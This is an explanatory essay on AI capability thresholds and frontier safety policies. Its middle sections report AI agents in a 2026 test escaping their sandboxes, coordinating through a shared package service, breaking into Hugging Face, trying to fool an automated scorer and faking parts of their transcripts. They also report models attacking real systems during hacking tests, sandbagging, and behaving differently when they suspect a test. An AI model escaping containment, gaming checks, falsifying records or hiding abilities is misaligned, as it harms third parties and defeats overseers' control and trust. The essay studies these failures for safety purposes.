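Some researchers think the most important safeguard is the design of the whole system, which a developer cannot add late. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, made one version of this argument in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Open Philanthropy's transcript of the 2013 discussion in which Steinhardt proposed his sliding scale. He compared advanced AI to autopilot software, which engineers structure very differently when they need guarantees about its behavior than when they only want to solve the problem with as little effort as possible. He expected the easiest route to AGI to be a jumble of machine learning methods that nobody thinking about safety from the beginning would have chosen.

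Yudkowsky's version allowed more of the safety work to be done late. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked him whether a safe AI could include a vision system that someone else had built without safety in mind. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, provided the component used a well-understood learning method and only interpreted the world. He was much more worried about components that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI's own code, because one mistake could permanently alter its goals. He thought developers might be able to reuse parts of an existing AI in a safe one, but probably could not retrofit the whole system with a safe design.

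Yudkowsky also doubted that testing could make up for a poor design. A system may behave well in 10,000 simulated trials and still fail in the real world, because conditions there differ from those its makers tested. He expected this difference to be greatest for an AI far more intelligent than any before it. Steinhardt replied that a system that repeated whatever had worked before, without any check on its own robustness, would not work well enough to be dangerous. He thought some of the robustness that safety requires would come from the ordinary work of making an AI useful.

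Experience since then gives some support to adding safety measures late. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that meeting its ASL-3 standard had been feasible, at a reasonable cost and without help from other companies. Today's language models also learn to refuse harmful requests mostly after they have acquired their general abilities. This reverses the order Muehlhauser recommended, and hundreds of millions of people use the resulting models.

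These successes mostly concern misuse by people. Neither the filters nor easily undone refusal training is evidence that a developer could correct the goals of a highly capable AI after building it. Nobody has a credible estimate of how long it would take to develop a way to do that, so developers cannot use the formula to decide where to set the trigger.

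## How can a dangerous capability arrive unannounced?

A model can pass the trigger without anyone noticing, and it can cause harm before anyone has finished testing it. The lead-time formula doesn't cover these cases, because it measures time from when a model reaches the trigger and assumes that the next round of tests will reveal this. A larger safety buffer would prevent some of these failures and more frequent tests would prevent others, but for several the only protection is a safeguard that is already running.

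### Sudden jumps in ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if only the larger models had it, so it could not be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. In a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of training compute, then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities behaved the same way, a developer might see only failures until it trained a model that could do harm.

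In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. If an answer has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, a model that gets nine right scores the same as one that gets none right.

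| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The underlying skill improves steadily, but scores that count only fully correct answers stay near zero and then rise rapidly. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit instead, the jumps they examined became smooth curves.

Harm can begin abruptly even when the skills behind it improve smoothly. If breaking into a network takes ten steps, for example, an attacker who gets nine of them right still has no way in. A developer can get some warning by scoring the steps separately, provided it knows what they are.

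Later work gave each side some support. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and that smoother scoring did not remove the effect. The same year, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict such jumps by giving weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. At the ninefold annual growth in effective compute that Anthropic treats as normal, that would give about seven and a half months' notice.

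A safety buffer covers a jump in capability if the buffer is larger than the jump, and testing partly trained versions of a model can reveal a jump before training ends. Either method may fail when a developer changes its training methods and a new model moves well ahead of the trend, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in hacking.

### Gains that come after the test

Testers measure a model with the tools and methods they have at the time, and users keep finding better ones afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One such technique, letting the model use more computing power while it works on an answer, has produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

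Simply repeating an attempt can reveal a capability that a test missed. If a model finds a working attack in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, while a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. The user also has to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy in hacking, where the attack either opens the system or doesn't, and much harder in biology, where checking one answer could take weeks in a laboratory.

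Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques of this kind in their 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated that most techniques raised benchmark scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using twenty times the compute, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic's first safety buffer was sixfold, so a typical technique would have used up most of it, and one of the best would have taken a model to more than three times the buffer's limit.

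Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan its work and use tools, is another source of late gains. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises a finding by the institute, a government research body, that scaffolding remains a key factor in improving the most advanced abilities. Agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) that can search and run code are becoming more useful for parts of biological design, and a developer that tested only the model without scaffolding would miss this improvement.

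Because these gains are partly predictable, buffers and repeated tests are the right remedies, as long as the developer has kept the weights private and can still tighten its filters. Developers can also draw out more of a model's ability when they first test it. In July 2026 tests, OpenAI let some agents write far more reasoning than its customers' models can, which gives a better idea of what future users might achieve. The extra reasoning also gave the agents time to find ways out of the test.

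### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers usually measure what one agent can do, but agents can work in groups. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. A year later, a much larger group of agents formed without anyone intending it.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI meant to isolate every agent in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment. But the agents shared a service for installing software packages, and they found they could use it to leave each other messages. Many of the agents that went looking had mistakenly been given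 impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw could not be exploited.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the non-profit Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

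Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without attacking Hugging Face. But they concluded from the benchmark's published description that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had never switched on, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

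Some of what the agents tried was possible only for a group. An agent could crash its own target program to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version that other agents had prepared. If the experiment failed, that agent would almost certainly fail its task, but the others would learn something. One coordinating agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed "recruiters" to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take such risks.

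Sharing also made rare successes available to every agent. If each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of discovering a particular method, there is a 91% chance that at least one of 1,200 will discover it, and the others can then copy it. Something similar happened on 11 July, when one agent found that it could upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return unrelated files. Another agent reproduced the attack and posted it, and hundreds of agents switched to it. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on the servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrative access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours later. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

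METR judged that even long-running agents of similar ability, working alone, would probably not have reached some of these milestones, but said this was hard to establish without further experiments. It also said that the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period it studied, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. The evidence that the agents organised themselves is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much this helped them.

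Testing single agents more often would not have revealed what the group could do. A buffer could account for teamwork if developers knew how much it adds, but a figure of 4.3 from one benchmark is little to go on. Developers could instead test large groups directly, but this is safe only if the agents cannot get out. A reader of one investigator's account asked why OpenAI had not used machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. OpenAI says that some tasks needed web pages or software packages, and that it had balanced security against usefulness based on what it understood of the threat at the time. After the break-in, it removed the package service from that environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections.

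### Harm before any release

A company's promise to check a model before release does not cover the preceding months. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the commercial model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

Both models ran without the filters that protect OpenAI's products. This is normal when testing hacking ability, because filters would block the behaviour testers want to measure. A dangerous-capability evaluation can therefore be one of the most dangerous things a developer does with a model. If the developer has committed to activating safeguards only after the test shows danger, those safeguards will not be in place during the test.

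OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

- 8 May: During training, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed.
- 12–13 May: Agents began to leave each other notes there.
- 26 May: Agents got onto the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.
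- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.
- 5 July: After the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face.

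Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, one of its customers, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, after they had set off another alarm inside its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

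OpenAI had observations but no rule for which of them had to stop the run, and in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the message board meant. The company has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe but, like Company A in the earlier example, it had not switched on this finished safeguard when it was needed.

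Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar failures, in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking tests. The outside partner that built the tests told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January 2026, which the company found in August while preparing files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training and found nothing else as serious. Such events therefore seem rare, although one went unnoticed for about seven months.

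AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported no real-world harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents METR has documented across the major AI companies.

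A buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level doesn't help if harm occurs during the test for the trigger, and testing more often creates more opportunities for such harm. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. To prevent this kind of failure, containment has to be in place before testing starts.

### Models that recognise a test

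Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, while most capability thresholds concern what it can do. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may perform below its ability on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

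A model that notices it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic tries to identify the cases in which it does by examining the model's internal activity and having a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in what direction.

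How far tests understate misbehaviour depends heavily on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, the testers will observe misbehaviour about 0.3% of the time. If it is suspicious in only 10% of real tasks, the true rate will be about 4.5%, or about 15 times the observed rate. If suspicion did not affect its behaviour, the two rates would be equal.

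Anthropic and AISI have already run into this problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models detected that they were being evaluated.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and excuse bad behaviour because the model believed nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models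 from other companies and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model has called its situation a simulation.

The clearest evidence of sandbagging comes from artificial set-ups. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, let models read a document stating that developers would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored too well. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then got more questions wrong. This shows that models can underperform strategically when they have an obvious reason to, but not that any model has hidden a dangerous ability in a company's real tests.

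Further training can undo some underperformance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) showed this with models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often brought the ability back. But testers need someone who can provide the demonstrations, which becomes difficult once a model can do things that no expert can. The models in the experiment also weren't trying to resist the new training.

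OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring covers real work, so it is much less artificial than tests, but it finds a problem only after the model has begun to act. AISI also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

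Running the same tests more often would repeat the same error. A buffer can absorb a modest shortfall in performance, but a model that deliberately hides an ability could hide all of it. Developers who cannot rule that out need some safeguards that stay on regardless of its test scores.

### Dangers missing from the list

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

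The companies did not mention a capability threshold in the announcement. The thresholds they and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 covered cyberattacks only in general terms. OpenAI's "High" level covered a model that could automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Google DeepMind had a level for models that gave substantial help with high-impact attacks. Anthropic was keeping cyber operations under review but had set no formal threshold for them. None of the three named the ability to find new mathematical weaknesses in encryption. Such a weakness might count as a vulnerability in OpenAI's sense, but a policy written for software flaws is a poor guide to it. The owner of a faulty program can often fix it within days, whereas a weakness in a common encryption method affects everyone who uses it.

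The researchers were not completely surprised, since both companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. But neither company had published a test result that would require it to have a particular safeguard ready. Now that the capability has appeared, they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

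The most important protection is also outside the developers' control, because everyone who depends on the affected methods has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace them several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They may therefore need almost seven months after the announcement, even though they knew about the problem before the public did. Other organisations have less information because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

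There is a good case that the testing worked. The companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models, told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings, which gave defenders some time. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This supports testing broadly for unexpected abilities as well as those on a list. A developer cannot set a buffer before a threshold it has not thought of, but it can restrict access to every new model and protect the weights until it better understands what the model can do. Neither precaution requires it to guess the danger correctly.

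### No clear moment to act

People sometimes fail to act on visible signs. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make everyone agree that AGI was close and that it was time to prepare. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

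Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge whether there is an emergency by watching others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks there are already plenty of warning signs about AI, but no equivalent of the fire alarm.

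Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he started one. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The player expects to need 20 more rolls at the start, and still expects to need 20 more just before the final roll. The comparison fits a field that depends on unpredictable breakthroughs, but it fits less well for abilities that follow a trend, such as METR's time horizons, where forecasts shorten as the date approaches.

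A steady rise in risk can also go unnoticed, because no single step stands out. If each new model were 10% riskier than the one before, every release would look much like the last, but after 24 releases the risk would be almost ten times as high. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments in this position, much like the one Collingridge identified in 1980.

Capability thresholds are partly an attempt to supply the missing alarm. If a company announces in advance what a certain test result means, its staff and competitors should find it easier to react to that result. This fails if the result is unclear, as Anthropic found when its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". But another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms largely because they have practised since childhood. On that view, even a somewhat arbitrary signal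 could work if a company had rehearsed its response. When OpenAI had a signal, in the alert on 27 June, the staff who investigated it decided that the run could continue.

The break-in itself came closer to an alarm. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She now thinks that within about six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that later groups may be better at hiding what they did. The July agents only partly support this forecast. They tried hard to falsify the records they thought the scorer would read, and faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, but Greenblatt notes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive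 people.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports that in September the company doubted whether the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic paused its releases two months later. The reaction to the break-in was faster than Yudkowsky's essay might suggest, but it came after an attack on another company.

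More frequent tests would show gradual change in more detail, but developers still would not know when to act, and a buffer would only move the same uncertainty to an earlier date. Developers do not need a clear signal if they commit to act on a fixed date, or to keep a safeguard on until somebody has shown that it is unnecessary. Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people learn that aliens will land in thirty years and start thinking about it that day. He argued that anyone who preferred to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to do it, and that people without one are procrastinating.

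## How do today's threshold policies differ from a plain promise to wait?

A frontier safety policy is an attempt at the kind of schedule Yudkowsky asked for, but based on observations instead of dates. An informal promise, such as Hassabis's hope for a pause near AGI, doesn't state when the pause would start or end. The leading companies now put some start and end conditions in writing for the dangers they expect soonest. For more distant dangers, their policies are often still close to a plain promise.

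### Karnofsky's worked example

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt them. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, he invented an example commitment so that a company's commercial and legal concerns would not affect the wording. It applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

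A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not release the model or even store it. This is much stricter than a promise about release alone, because a company whose security is too weak is in breach as soon as a training run that produces such a model ends. In practice, the company has to stop training when the warning signs appear.

Karnofsky's main argument for this form of policy is that people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Suppose one executive thinks there is an 80% chance that a model will reach the threshold within two years, and another thinks the chance is 2%. The first expects to need the safeguards soon, and the second expects to pay for little more than testing, so both can accept the rule. But they also have to agree in advance on what would count as reaching the threshold, or they will have the same argument again if a test result is ambiguous.

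Threshold policies also help with planning. Testers know which ability to look for, and engineers can work back from the date the company expects a model to have it. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to greatly speed up hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Karnofsky hoped that companies would compete on safeguards once they needed them to build powerful models, and that governments could later enforce rules that companies had already tried out.

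### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- Models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- Models that can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy inside an important organisation that they could carry out sabotage leading to a global catastrophe.
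- Models that automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

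Anthropic's own list of measures is close to the industry standard for known weapons. Anthropic names the filters, access controls and other measures it will maintain, and it expects to meet the standard continuously. The gap is much wider for automated research, where the industry standard calls for a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list for automated research consists of security research, logging, audits and better testing, with no guarantee that these will be enough.

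The research threshold is unusually specific. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if the pace of AI progress either doubles or is expected by the company to double, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause that will lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. For example, if the pace would have halved without AI tools but they kept it level, AI would be doubling the rate of progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may simply continue. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that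 redefines a threshold as its models approach it has some of the same freedom as one that never wrote the threshold down. With a written threshold, however, outsiders can read each change and the reason for it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose much of the risk.

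Anthropic firmly commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. These conditions replaced a broader commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a company is under the most pressure to neglect safety. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

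The current policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, some with target dates, such as the January 2027 deadline for finding holes in the company's filters. A date has an advantage over a capability threshold because a misleading test result cannot delay the work. However, Anthropic describes these as public goals and not hard commitments. It says it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it cannot meet them.

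### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model at the High level must have suitable security during development and safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level must have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

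In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind likewise uses a baseline without generative AI, according to METR's collection of policy texts. A fixed baseline prevents a company from approving a series of small increases that together exceed its limit. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous model, and the company sets its limit at five. If the company compares each model only with its predecessor, none will cross the limit, even though the third will be six points above the 2021 baseline.

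Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need for each. It calls these minimums Critical Capability Levels, and they cover misuse, AI research and misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Under its 2024 framework, the company would choose safeguards case by case, and it planned to match particular safeguards to particular levels later.

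The table compares the three policies with an informal promise of the kind Hassabis described.

| | Informal promise | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | None, or only "near AGI" | Four capability thresholds | High and Critical levels in three areas | Critical levels, with earlier alert thresholds |
| Testing schedule | None | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months, and extra analyses for riskier models | Before releasing a frontier model | Before a new model's first outside release, and after major gains |
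| Safeguards specified in advance | No | In detail for current dangers, as a standard of argument for later ones | Mostly for High, not yet for Critical | In broad types, with much left to judgement |
| What it restricts | Unclear | Development and release, in two situations | Release at High, development too at Critical | Development and release |
| Who decides | Whoever leads the project | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on internal advice | Internal governance bodies |
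| Outside review | None | Required for some reports, without a veto | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |
| If safeguards are late | Nothing stated | Delay in two situations, otherwise a judgement | No release at High, no further development at Critical | Release or development can stop |

All three policies are clearly better than the informal promise at naming a trigger, but they differ from it much less on who decides. A company that writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges its own results can still convince itself not to pause, although it has to do so in front of employees and outsiders who have read the policy.

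Anthropic goes furthest on outside review, but it must commission a full review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. The trust can also request a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They receive an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They cannot block a release, and the company may make its decision before they finish.

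METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what such a reviewer can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. Five days after that, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

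Reviewers who work inside a company could respond faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He wants legislation to include them, along with mandatory risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

OpenAI has since written a narrower rule that is closer to Karnofsky's form than much of its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring for training and tests in which models use tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff had no such rule when a security tool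 raised an alert on 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and they let the run continue.

### What the policies still defer

In March 2025, two months before it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic dropped its commitment to write the tests for each new level, such as ASL-4, by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, and promised to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

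Anthropic's current policy uses ASLs only for safeguards that already exist. The company found that listing controls for future models was too rigid, so for those models it instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers it should cover. This partly addresses Ord's worry about nearsightedness. A list of controls written in 2023 would probably not have covered hundreds of agents passing notes through a package service, but a requirement that no outsider can steal the weights remains useful when attack methods change.

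The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually decide. For now, Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments. It would also be writing the details of its safeguards when a delay would hurt it most.

OpenAI left a similar gap at its Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Almost seventeen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, two weeks before that announcement, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework and defining stronger security requirements for its research. Axios'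 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

OpenAI also lists abilities that it is studying but has not yet set thresholds for, including working independently for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards. Since the Hugging Face attack, at least some of these abilities are no longer a distant concern.

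G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, explicitly includes this kind of deferral in its framework. It will define its next capability threshold once a model reaches the first. It will then have to work out what the next danger looks like, which test would detect it and which safeguards are needed, while its models may still be improving. If this work added four months to the 14 months of delays in the earlier example, the highest safe trigger would fall from 2.7 hours to 1.25.

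A company can reasonably leave open the technical details of a safeguard it won't need until much later, but it has less reason to leave open who will define the requirement, by what date, and what the company will refrain from doing until then. OpenAI's framework partly covered the last point, since it required safeguards during the development of a Critical model even though the company had not yet specified them.

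### From Seoul to twelve policies

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

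*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had missed the deadline to publish a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

Some companies published policies without making if-then commitments. By METR's count, all twelve policies covered safeguards for release and eleven covered protection of the weights, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had thresholds and conditions for both kinds of halt, so half of the policies had all the main parts of the if-then commitments Karnofsky describes. Cohere, a Canadian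 company, had none of these.

Since then, the largest companies have mostly been revising their policies. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and amended the new one four times by July, and Google DeepMind issued a new version in April. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document explaining how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that those laws built on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

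### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

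Researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. They gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored governance, another scored the remaining parts, and two more checked every score for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
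|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
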